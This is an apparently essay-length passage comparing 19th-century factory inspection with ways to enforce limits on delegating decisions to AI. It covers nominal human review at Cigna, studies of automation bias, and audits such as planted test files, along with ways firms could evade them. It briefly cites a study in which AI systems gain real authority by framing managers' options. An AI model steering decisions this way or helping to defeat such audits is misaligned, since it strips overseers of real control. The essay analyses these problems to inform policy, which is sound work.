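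The working day also grew in steps too small to attract attention. Charles Turner Thackrah, a doctor in Leeds, described in 1831 how a large manufacturer with urgent orders asked his workers to return from dinner five minutes early. Other mills copied him, and five minutes became ten. Some mills then had people eat breakfast while they worked. Ten minutes a day adds up to an hour a week, but no owner could restore the lost time on his own without losing money.

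### Four inspectors and about 3,000 mills

The act of 1833 created four government inspectors. The idea came from manufacturers, mainly those who wanted other mills to keep hours as short as their own. An inspector could enter any working mill, question the children, summon witnesses and, at first, judge cases as a magistrate would. But Britain had about 3,000 textile mills, or 750 for each inspector. An inspector who visited three mills a day for 250 days a year would have reached each mill once, so an owner who broke the law on an ordinary working day had about a one in 300 chance of being visited that day. The inspectors' assistants had no right of entry until 1844.

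An inspector who did visit a mill still had to establish the children's ages. England did not register births until 1837, and parents who needed a child's wages had reason to overstate the child's age. The act therefore required a doctor to certify that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. Dentists and cow doctors signed some certificates. Families also sent an older child to the doctor and gave the certificate to a younger one. A boy in Glasgow went from doctor to doctor and sold his certificates for a shilling or two each. The inspectors responded by choosing the doctors themselves. In Manchester, they also had doctors keep duplicate certificates and compare them with the children in the mill.

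Night work was much easier to detect. Horner, the Manchester inspector, told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that competing manufacturers kept a check on one another at night, because lit windows showed that a mill was running. But no one could tell from the street that a ten-year-old had worked nine hours that day instead of eight. So the critics are right about one common breach but wrong about others.

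Prosecution figures from these years are hard to interpret. Jeans cites the inspectors' reports for 1835, which said that one mill owner in eleven had been convicted of breaking the act. Lord Ashley (later Lord Shaftesbury) thought the share would have been much larger if fewer magistrates had been mill owners or their friends. In a report reproduced by the Peel Web, Horner judged that most mills observed the main provisions fairly well, though he had needed to prosecute many others. Neither Ashley nor Horner could count the breaches that inspectors had missed.

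### How relays hid the hours

The act of 1833 allowed young people to work twelve hours a day, at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. Owners could therefore stagger the hours. Under this relay system, they sent workers out for rests and meals at different times and kept the machines running.

In 1849, the legal limit for women and young people was ten hours of work a day. Suppose an inspector found a fifteen-year-old girl at her machine at 8 p.m. The manager could say that she had rested from two o'clock until half past five. To disprove this, the inspector would have had to watch her all day or persuade her to testify against her employer. Such excuses became easier to make as the gap grew between the period in which work was legal and the hours allowed for work and meals.

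| Rule | Legal period (hours) | Permitted work | Meals | Time left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833, children under 13 | 15 | 9 at most | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1833, ages 13 to 17 | 15 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1847, women and young people | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1850, women and young people | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 cut the hours each person could work but not the period of the day in which mills could employ them, which made cheating easier to hide. By 1849, 114 mills in Horner's district used relays, staggering workers' hours across that period. Even relays that kept to the limit were hard on the workers. A visitor to one factory found 335 women and young people who had to leave at odd times in any weather, and some lived two miles away, too far to go home for an hour.

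### Rewriting the law so that a breach could be seen

Parliament had tried to stop relays with an 1844 act that counted everyone's hours from when the first child or young person in the mill started work. The act required young people and women to take their meals at the same time and barred them from staying in a workroom during meals. Mills also had to keep time by a public clock. Most of these provisions came from the inspectors, who had learned which excuses they could not disprove.

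The wording on relays was too weak. Several magistrates refused to convict, and after one bench had dismissed the same case three times, Horner said he could no longer stop relays anywhere in its area. One manager told him that mills working by relays could defy twenty inspectors. In 1848 the home secretary advised the inspectors not to prosecute relays unless they had reason to believe that someone had worked too long. The English inspectors kept prosecuting, while their Scottish colleague accepted the advice. A test case reached the Court of Exchequer in 1850. The judge thought that Parliament had probably meant to ban relays, but he found that the law's wording did not ban them.

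The act of 1850 removed the spare hours by fixing the working day at 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. or 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. On Saturdays work had to stop at 2 p.m. An inspector who found a girl at her machine at 8 p.m. no longer needed to know when she had started, because her presence at that hour proved the breach.

This is a proxy rule, which regulates something easy to observe in place of the law's real target. Parliament wanted to prevent exhaustion, so inspectors checked the time. To get an enforceable limit, the workers' allies accepted two more hours of work a week, and some campaigners called Ashley a traitor for agreeing. The rule banned honest relays as well as dishonest ones.

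The Factory Act of 1850 fixed the working day for women and young people but left out children under thirteen, whose hours still came under the act of 1844. In 1850 the inspectors found 257 mills in which 3,742 children stayed on to help the men after the women and young people had gone home. Parliament gave children the same fixed day in 1853, twenty years after it had created the inspectors.

Later court records show how simple the charges became. In an 1862 list of prosecutions from The National Archives, a factory owner near Abergavenny was charged with employing two young people and two children after 2 p.m. on a Saturday. In Glasgow in 1893, three assistants found 21 firms working illegal hours, and the inspector prosecuted them all, according to the home secretary's answer in Hansard. In 1894 courts dismissed only 75 of 3,220 cases under the Factory Acts, about 2% (figures from Hansard).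 Inspectors presumably brought the cases they expected to win, so the low dismissal rate doesn't show how many breaches they missed, but it does suggest that they could prove what they alleged, which Horner often could not do in 1849. Better drafting partly explains the visible breaches that critics of the comparison have in mind.

### Who decides when a person signs

An inspector who visited a bank at any hour to check whether it had delegated its loan decisions to AI would see loan officers opening files and signing letters, whether or not the officers were making the decisions.

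In a 1997 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a manager can either work to find out which option is best or approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes. A manager who approves without checking keeps formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority.

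Software can take the subordinate's place. In the earlier example, a review cost $200 and a missed error cost $2,000, so the firm saved money by skipping the review once the software erred in fewer than one case in ten. A bank in that position can keep its loan officer and have her sign the software's decisions without reading them. Her job title and legal powers stay the same, and this can happen without anyone intending to break a rule.

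An officer who reads every file can still lose real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system can gain real authority by choosing which options a manager sees and how it describes them. Part of that authority may belong to the company that trained the system. Park tested four models on 20 business decisions with two options each. The tests included Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model to follow chosen values. After the training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. This rigidity can be useful, for example when a manager wants help with something dangerous. But an inspector who examined only the bank would miss choices the developer made before the bank bought the software.

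### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

American health insurance provides the best-documented case of nominal review. Many states already limit delegation by requiring a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records of the insurer Cigna and found that its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared the test or treatment with a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty refusals took about ten seconds.

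Refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for two months. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but would not give details. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that they had used the system to reject claims quickly.

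The program needed no advanced AI. Cigna had adopted it more than a decade earlier, and it did little more than match codes against a list. Because doctors reviewed its refusals only nominally, it became profitable to refuse claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that a refusal with a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had been paying for the test. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so complaints would have revealed very little about how it made its decisions.

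### Careful reviewers who still defer

Haste is only one cause of nominal review. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The radiologists did look at the images, and a record of their working time would have shown nothing unusual.

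People do not always defer to software. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. An inspector therefore can't assume that a reviewer who agrees with the software has deferred to it, especially if the software is usually right.

Courts have sometimes examined whether the people who signed off on a decision had any real part in it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because the company had not shown what they knew or did. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court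 of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't always avoid European data protection rules on automated decisions by having an officer give final approval.

These rulings show that outsiders can sometimes establish who had real authority, especially when the company has to prove that its reviewers did something. But the drivers needed lawyers and years of litigation, and the court examined a handful of decisions, fewer than the number of refusals Cigna's doctors signed in a minute.

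### Firms that classify themselves

Some recent laws let employers judge whether a person is making the decisions. From January 2027, California will require many businesses to give workers notices, explanations and some rights to opt out when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules do not apply if a person is sufficiently involved. This test is demanding on paper, because the reviewer must understand the software's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. But the Roosevelt Institute points out that employers assess their own compliance and that workers cannot challenge the assessment. Its further claim that nobody can verify what employers say may go too far, since California's privacy agency can audit businesses, but an auditor would still have to find out what the reviewers actually did. The "appropriate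 human involvement" in the ILO's Convention No. 193 raises the same difficulty.

New York City's experience suggests that, without such audits, employers can escape a rule by how they describe their decisions. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law on software that screens job applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* explains that employers must disclose these tools to the public and applicants and get an independent audit for bias, and that applicants can ask for another method. The law is a disclosure rule and doesn't stop employers from delegating. Under the city's regulations, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that a manager weighs everything equally is therefore exempt.

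Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that posted no audit may not use such software or may have decided the law does not cover it. The city would also have trouble finding out. *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (Kelley and Rogers, 2025) reports that the agency responsible cannot open investigations on its own initiative and had received no complaints as of 2024.

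New York's law relies on complaints, as British factory law did before 1833. Mill workers knew their hours, even if they were afraid to report them, but a rejected applicant usually can't know how much an automated score counted in the decision. The city also relies on self-reporting to track its own government's use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that agencies themselves declare which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list was the longest so far.

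### Delegating when nobody can see

People also seem a little more willing to delegate when others can't tell. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), pairs of participants played five short games for money, such as dividing a sum or choosing whether to cooperate. Some could hand their decision to ChatGPT, and they did so 38% of the time when the other player would know and 42% when the other player wouldn't.

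Four percentage points is a small difference, and a game between strangers is very different from business at a bank. But the experiment also suggests why firms might want to hide what they delegate. Players who knew they were facing ChatGPT were less generous and less trusting, even though a person still received the winnings, and expected payoffs fell by about 6%. When players could not tell, their behavior did not change. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann similarly found across 13 experiments that people had less trust in those who admitted to using AI. A rule that makes firms disclose delegation may therefore discourage it slightly, but may also put honest firms at a disadvantage to those that hide it.

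A delegated decision has no visible sign comparable to the lit windows of a factory running after hours, and outsiders are unlikely to notice the delegation by themselves. When Dvorak and colleagues showed people sets of decisions and asked which came from ChatGPT, the participants struggled to tell, even with a bonus for correct answers.

### What logs and chips reveal

Supporters of delegation limits can fairly reply that software keeps better records than any mill did. Horner had no record of every child's movements through the day and would have welcomed one. A loan system can record who opened a file, for how long, what the software recommended and what the officer decided. The Cigna story depended on such records, because the company gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

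But reporters had to get Cigna's spreadsheets from inside the company, and a firm that expects an inspector can choose what its software records. Even a complete log shows only what happened on the screen, so the inspector must infer whether the officer thought about the decision. A law could at least specify what firms must record and who may read it, as the 1844 act did when it required mills to keep registers and gave inspectors the right to demand extracts.

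Another reply is that governments could monitor the hardware. Large AI data centers use as much electricity as a city and show up on satellite images. Governments could also track where advanced chips go and perhaps check how much computation a developer uses to train a model. This might work for the caps that Aguirre proposes, but it would do little to enforce a limit on delegation.

Counting a bank's chips cannot show whether a model or a loan officer decided each loan. A model that uses 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, needs about 200 billion operations for each word fragment it processes. A loan file of 50,000 fragments then takes about 10¹⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can process that file in 25 seconds, and 1,000 such files in about seven hours. By this rough calculation, one chip could handle a sizable bank's daily lending,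 and it would do the same work if an officer then spent five hours on each file.

### Proxy rules for delegation

The history of the Factory Acts suggests looking for a breach that an inspector can prove without knowing what anyone was thinking. A minimum review time is one candidate. If the law required five minutes per case, an inspector could compare the number of decisions with the hours on the payroll. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At five minutes each, that would have taken more than 10,000 hours, about seven times the total number of hours in those two months.

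A firm can still meet the minimum review time without giving the case any thought. The officer can leave a file open while answering email, or the firm can hire cheaper staff to sit in front of the screen. When a mill worker went home at six, she got the rest the law was meant to give her, but a reviewer who waits five minutes before clicking may not have used any judgment. The minimum does reduce the incentive to cheat, because a firm that has to pay for the five minutes anyway saves less by skipping the thinking.

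Regulators could also look at how often reviewers overrule the software. Suppose a bank's software errs in 2% of cases and a careful officer catches half of the errors. The chance that she overrules nothing in 1,000 files is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. An officer who overrules nothing in that many files is almost certainly not reading them, so the overrule rate works well as a warning sign. It would work badly as a quota, because if the law required officers to overrule 5% of decisions, even a perfect officer would have to reverse three correct decisions in every hundred as well as the two wrong ones. The bank would end up with 97 correct decisions, compared with 98 if it had left the software alone. A bank could also meet the quota by setting its software to make a few obvious mistakes for the officer to find.

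Planted test cases come closer to measuring attention. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners react. An inspector could slip 20 loan files with serious errors into an officer's work and require her to catch at least 15. If a careful officer catches 90% of such errors, she fails the test about 1% of the time. An officer who reads only half her files, and so catches 45%, passes less than 1% of the time.

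The easiest way for the bank to evade the test would be to have its software look for the planted files and warn the officer, who would then pass the test and ignore everything else. To prevent this, the inspector would need to plant errors that a person notices but the software misses, and these become rarer as the software improves. Planted files also test only whether an officer can find mistakes, which is just part of making a decision. Two careful people can disagree about whether to lend to a new restaurant without either making an error.

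Tamper-proof approval records would help with all three methods. Each entry can include a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. If an outside body holds copies of the fingerprints, the bank can't rewrite last year's approvals undetected after a complaint. But secure records don't prove that anyone considered a decision before approving it, since a person can click without reviewing it and a simple program can do the clicking.

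A stronger version would make the officer record a decision before the software shows its own, and timestamps could prove the order. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on bad AI advice when they were made to think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice, though they disliked it. But an officer could still ask a chatbot on her phone, and the bank would have to pay for a full human decision every time.

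The closest equivalent of the 1850 rule might be to ban software recommendations for a short list of grave decisions. Software could arrange the file and check the arithmetic, but not produce a score or a proposed answer. Finding either one anywhere in the bank's system would prove a breach, just as finding a girl at her machine at 8 p.m. did. Like the 1850 act, the ban would also forbid some harmless and useful practices, such as a second opinion that the officer reads only after deciding. Software could still influence the officer by how it arranged the file. And where the software is better than people, borrowers or patients would be harmed by mistakes that its recommendations might have prevented.

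No single proxy seems likely to detect excessive delegation as well as the clock detected excessive working hours. Using the proxies together would make cheating more expensive, since a bank would have to pay people to sit with the files, fake some reversals and detect the planted cases. At some point it may be cheaper to let the officer read the files, though this becomes less likely as the software improves.

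### Inspectors inside an AI company

The AI industry's closest equivalent to a factory inspector may be an outside evaluator who works at a developer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluation group, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

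| | Factory inspectors after 1833 | METR staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 6 |
| Workplaces | About 3,000 mills | One company |
| Access | A legal right of entry | The company's permission |
| When they find a problem | They could prosecute | They can publish |

Six people at one company can look much more closely than Horner could at 750 mills, which helps with questions such as whether a model behaves safely or whether a developer's account of its risks is sound. They might also notice the kind of training choices Park describes. But unlike a mill owner, who could not send an inspector away, Anthropic can withdraw its permission. A voluntary arrangement with one company also does nothing to check its competitors, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to offer one.

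For delegation, the larger problem is that the decisions are made inside the organizations that use the AI. METR's staff can't see whether a loan officer in Ohio reads the file before she signs. Anthropic may be able to see that a bank sends it thousands of loan files a day, but not what the bank's employees do with the answers. If a bank runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer can't see the files either.

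Bank examiners already have a legal right to read loan files and question staff, so they could compare caseloads with working hours or plant test files without any new power of entry. Many countries also have inspectors for hospitals, insurers and airlines. Unlike arms inspectors in a rival state, these examiners and inspectors work for a government that can compel firms to open their records. They would need training and more staff, and they would have to learn which excuses they can't disprove, as Horner's colleagues did. But most firms that use AI to hire people, choose suppliers or set prices have no such examiner, so to inspect them a government would have to start roughly where Britain did in 1833.

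## Whether rising wealth makes limits affordable

Some economic historians think that Britain's factory laws, which only four inspectors enforced, did little to end child labor. In their view, children left the mills because machines took over their tasks and parents became rich enough to do without their children's wages. That offers some hope to people who want limits on delegation to AI. If AI makes a country much richer, its citizens may be willing to pay for slower, human decisions that look too expensive now.

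### What reduced child labor in British mills

The economic historian Clark Nardinelli (1980) made the best-known case against the laws in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*. He used inspectors' reports and earlier official inquiries to track children's share of the textile workforce. In 1835, about 56,000 children under 13 worked in textile factories, or 15.9% of the workers. By 1838 there were 33,000, or 7.9%, and by 1850 the share was 6.8%.

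Nardinelli concluded that the acts at most sped up a change that had started earlier, even though the change looks like a success for the law because inspectors began to enforce the 1833 act only after the 1835 count. In a 1788 survey of 143 water-powered mills, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machines, but that survey may have used a broader definition of a child.

Part of Nardinelli's explanation is the steam engine. Early mills stood beside rivers, often far from towns, and some owners who were short of workers brought in children from workhouses. Steam let owners build in towns, where they could hire adults. Nardinelli estimated from the records of individual districts and factories that children made up about 21% of the workforce in water-powered mills in 1835 and 14% in steam-powered ones. If an industry split evenly between the two had switched entirely to steam,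 the share of children would have fallen from 17.5% to 14% without any law. He thought the true difference was probably larger. He also pointed to the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine that mills adopted gradually over the following decades.

As incomes rose, fewer parents needed their children's pay, so fewer sent them to work. Nardinelli concluded that the Factory Acts "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4165*, 2023). The historian Carolyn Tuttle finds it fairly convincing that the laws deterred few employers or families. Fines were small and enforcement was loose, so the acts worked like a low tax on hiring children.

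*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) disputes both the early decline and the explanation. From 1844 mills had to keep doctors' certificates of children's ages and a register of their school attendance. These records survive for two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. The sample is the children aged 8 to 12 who worked there during the week of the 1851 census. The paper uses their parents' names and addresses from the certificates to look for each child in the census.

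They found 184 of the 208 children. The census recorded only 116 of them as cotton workers and listed nearly all the others as scholars. It missed about a third of the child workers, most often younger brothers and sisters, whose small wages parents may not have thought worth reporting. After correcting the cotton figures, You and Tertzakian estimate that at least 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in 1851, or 72,000 if the census undercounted the other textile trades at the same rate. Both estimates are higher than the inspectors' count for 1835.

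This comparison is loose, because the census also covered textile work outside the inspected factories, and the industry had grown. Inspectors counted nearly 600,000 textile workers in 1850. If all 58,000 children had worked in those factories, they would have made up about 10% of the workforce, or about 12% if there were 72,000. The share of children probably fell after 1835, but by much less than the inspectors' reports suggest.

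The two firms' records also suggest that better machines did not simply eliminate child labor. At the Strutt mills, which were among the best equipped in the country, children made up 17.9% of the workforce in 1838 and 22% in 1841, before the share fell to 11.5% in 1844. The number of children then stayed roughly level until 1860. At Quarry Bank, better spinning frames had moved children out of three spinning rooms and into other tasks by 1851, when 36 still worked at the mill in winding, carding and mule spinning. Large modern firms could also more easily pay for the schooling that the law required, so smaller mills may have given up child labor sooner than these two did.

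You and Tertzakian think the early acts did little to reduce the number of children in factories, and the act of 1844 even lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. But the same act cut the longest normal working day for children under 13 from nine hours to six and a half. If the number of children stayed the same and each had been working the full nine hours, their total hours would have fallen by 28%, which a count of workers would not show.

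The later figures fit poorly with every explanation. In the inspectors' returns that Tuttle reports, the share of workers under 13 rose from 4.6% in 1850 to 10.4% in 1869, while wages were rising and machines were improving. Nardinelli attributes the increase to owners hiring more children to replace the hours they lost when the law put children on half-time. On his timeline, the decline resumed in the 1880s, after Parliament had made school compulsory, so a law eventually contributed to it.

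### The American state laws

The United States is a better test case because states adopted child labor laws at different times. Between 1880 and 1930, the share of American children aged 10 to 13 who worked fell from roughly 16% to 3%. Most of the decline was on farms, which the state laws on factory work didn't cover.

Using the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910, Carolyn Moehling found in 1999 that a minimum age of 14 for factory work had only a small effect on child labor in factories. She compared 13-year-olds, whom the limit barred from factories, with 14-year-olds, whom it did not, in states with and without the limit. Suppose, for example, that factory work fell by 5 percentage points among 13-year-olds and 4 among 14-year-olds in states that adopted the limit, and by 4 and 3.5 points in the other states. The younger group's extra decline would be 1 point in the states with the new limit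 and half a point in the others, so the law would explain half a point of the 5-point decline among 13-year-olds.

She used samples of the census. Feigenbaum and Russo (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used the complete records from 1880 to 1930 and found large effects. The laws reduced child labor most in the biggest cities, among the children of immigrants and in families whose parents worked in manufacturing. The results were mixed for Black children and for rural white children. This is roughly what one would expect, since reformers wrote the laws with urban factories in mind. The economist Sonja Fagernäs found that the laws worked better in states that required parents to register births, which made it harder to lie about a child's age.

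Juan Manuel Puerta, writing for VoxEU, looked at employers instead. Between 1900 and 1920, new child labor laws slowed growth by up to 2% a year in the industries that relied most on children, but by only 0.1% in the average industry. If employers had ignored the laws, growth would hardly have slowed in this way.

Puerta's figures also show how loosely child labor follows income. In 1900, income per person in the United States was about $4,900 in 2000 prices, and about 22% of children worked. Latin America in 2000 was poorer, at about $3,900, but only 16% of its children worked. In the richest countries the share was 7%. The definitions differ somewhat between the two periods. Still, greater wealth seems to have made child labor less common without being the only thing that determined its rate.

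### How working hours fell

Adults' working hours also fell as countries grew richer. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) finds that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over the long run, or about half over 150 years. The postwar United States, where hours show no trend, is an exception. A higher wage means losing more pay for each hour off, but it also lets people afford more time off. Boppart and Krusell can explain the long decline if the second effect is slightly stronger.

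Comparisons between countries today suggest a larger role for the law. Gethin and Saez (2025), in *Global Working Hours*, collected surveys from 160 countries and found that total hours per adult depend only weakly on a country's development, partly because men's hours fall with development while women's rise. People in countries with high taxes on work tend to work less, but this link disappears once Gethin and Saez account for rules on working time and for how many people have formal jobs. In the IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), Gethin attributes shorter hours in rich countries mainly to such rules and the spread of formal contracts.

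Causation may run the other way, since voters who already want more time off are more likely to pass laws that provide it. The effects of income and law are also hard to separate, because a limit on the working week does little for a street seller without an employer, and formal jobs become more common as a country gets richer. So wealth may shorten hours partly by making the rules enforceable.

### How a ban can make itself unnecessary

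*The Economics of Child Labor* (Basu and Van, 1998) gives the best argument that a law can achieve something rising incomes alone would not. It assumes that parents send a child to work only when the family would otherwise be too poor, and that adults can do the work children do.

Suppose that a town has 100 families, each with one adult and one child. A family needs 10 a day to get by, and a child does half as much work as an adult. If L is the total amount of labor on offer, counted in adults, employers pay an adult

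w = 22 − 0.1 × L

If only the adults work, L is 100 and the adult wage is 12. Parents can live on that, so they keep their children at home. If the children work too, L is 150 and the adult wage is 7. Parents can't support a family on 7, so each child works and earns 3.5, and the family lives on 10.5. Both situations are stable. In the poorer one, low wages lead parents to send their children to work, which helps keep wages low.

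If the town is stuck at the low wage, a ban on child labor moves it to the high one. Each family's income rises from 10.5 to 12, even though the child no longer earns anything. The legislature could then repeal the ban with no effect, because no parent who earns 12 wants to send a child to work. In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, a ban lasts because parents come to have smaller families, while in this example higher wages are enough.

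The result depends on how productive the town is. The table compares it with a poorer town and a richer one. Families need 10 in all three.

| Town | Adult wage if children work | Family income if children work | Adult wage if they don't | What a ban does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 6 | 9 | 8 | Each family loses 1 |
| Middling | 7 | 10.5 | 12 | Each family gains 1.5 |
| Rich | 11 | 16.5 | 14 | Nothing, since parents already keep children at home |

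Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have passed through all three stages. In the early nineteenth century only the low-wage outcome was possible, by the middle of the century both were, and by 1900 only the high-wage outcome remained. A ban on child labor would have been hard to enforce and perhaps harmful in the first stage, useful in the second and redundant in the third. This is a conjecture, but it can fit much of Nardinelli's evidence. On this account, economic growth made the high-wage outcome possible, but for some decades a country could still have needed a law to reach it.

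A ban that covers only some employers may achieve nothing. In the middling town, if the law applies to two-thirds of firms or fewer, those firms can hire all the adults they need while the others hire the children, and wages don't change. In the 1851 census, textiles accounted for only about 17% of working children aged 8 to 12. By this reasoning, the early Factory Acts were too narrow to raise wages across the country, although they could have done so in towns where most jobs were in mills. Partial bans can also do harm. When garment makers in Bangladesh dismissed children in the 1990s because they expected an American import ban, some of the children ended up in brick-breaking or prostitution.

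Alessandro Cigno adds that when officials can't see some work, such as work at home, a ban can apply only to paid work. Such a ban may reduce child labor even where a ban on all work would not have sustained itself.

The firms' owners pay for the change. If the wage equals the value that the last worker adds, firms in the middling town make a total profit of 1,125 when children work and 500 when they don't. The ban gives the families 150 more and costs the owners 625. The low-wage outcome also depends on the owners keeping the profits. If the families shared the 1,125 equally, each would have 11.25 on top of the adult wage of 7, and no parent would need a child's earnings.

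A limit on delegation would probably not sustain itself in the same way. If the law reserves loan decisions for people, banks need more loan officers and have to pay them more. If their pay rises from $40 to $50 an hour, a five-hour decision costs $250 instead of $200, so a bank saves more by secretly letting software decide. Employers in the middling town would also have liked to keep hiring children at low wages, but parents stopped sending their children to work once wages had risen, whereas higher pay for loan officers doesn't lead anyone to withdraw software from the market.

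Basu and Van mention another way a ban can last, an idea they credit to the economist Albert Hirschman. People's moral views depend partly on what they are used to, so a society that bans child labor for a while may come to find it shocking. Limits on delegation could last for the same reason. People who have always been able to discuss a loan with the person deciding it may be outraged when a bank takes that away. But habit can also work against a limit, because people who have grown up with automated decisions may see no reason to pay for human ones.

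### What people will pay and what a limit costs

The claim that wealth ended child labor combines two changes. As incomes rise, people become willing to give up more for the sake of a standard. Call the most they would give up V. Technology changes how much output they have to give up to keep the standard, which we can call C. They can afford the standard, in the sense of thinking it worth the price, when

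V > C

For child labor, both changes eventually helped. Parents with higher wages cared more about keeping a child at school than about the child's pay, so V rose. Machines that broke fewer threads needed fewer children to retie them, so C fell, though unevenly, as the children in Quarry Bank's winding room show.

AI may also raise V by making people richer. But as AI systems improve, a rule that keeps people in charge of decisions means giving up more, so C rises too.

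Suppose a country's income doubles from 100 to 200, and the amount its people would give up to keep certain decisions in human hands rises from 5 to 16, or from 5% of income to 8%. If a limit on delegating those decisions to AI costs 10 throughout, it is 5 more than people would accept at first, but affordable later. If AI has meanwhile become so useful that the limit now costs 100, it is 84 more than they would accept. People are then further from accepting the limit than when they were poorer, even though they care about it more.

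Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science correctly for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. They also estimate that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing power and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries.

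They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader of their post suspected that investors' subsidies explain part of the fall in price, and another expected the price of finished and checked work to fall much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline, of five- to tenfold a year, and adds that the newest models have become more expensive to run.

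Cheaper AI raises the cost of a limit only up to a point. Suppose a human decision on a loan costs $200, software does the same work for $100, and the software's price falls 13-fold a year. A rule requiring the human decision costs the bank an extra $100 per file at first, $192 after one year and $199 after two. After that, cheaper software barely changes the extra cost per file, although the human decision may still delay work that software has made much faster.

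The cost keeps growing because of decisions that nobody would pay a person to make. Suppose a supplier overcharges a firm by $5, which the firm could recover by studying the invoice and the contract. If the software costs $7.69 per case, the firm lets the overcharge go, but at 59 cents it gains $4.41, or $4.4 million over a million such cases. It would lose all of this gain if every case needed a $200 human decision. A legislature could exempt trivial decisions, which would reduce the cost considerably. But cheap software will also make many less trivial decisions worthwhile, such as adjusting each patient's medicine every day, and exempting those would weaken the limit much more.

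### If AI makes people much richer

Optimists can reply that a doubling of income is far too modest an assumption. Industrialization took generations to make Britain rich, and AI might produce far more wealth in less time. Suppose V keeps rising 3.2-fold each time income doubles, as it did in the example.

| Income | V | V as a share of income | Cost if it stays at 100 | Cost if it stays at half of income |
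|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 8% | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 101 | 17% | 100 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 1,505 | 50% | 100 | 1,500 |

If the limit always costs 100, people will accept it once their income is about 600. If it always costs half of what they earn, they won't accept it until their income reaches about 3,000, or 30 times the starting level. Such growth is possible, but most decisions would have passed to AI before people could afford the limit.

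The history of working hours partly supports the optimists. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, it rises almost 20-fold in 150 years. People who halve their working hours over that time give up half of the income they could have had, and Boppart and Krusell's figures imply that people in many countries did roughly this. But they gave up the income slowly, and they enjoyed the free time themselves. The benefit of a delegation limit is shared with everyone and may come much later, so each person has less reason to give up income for it.

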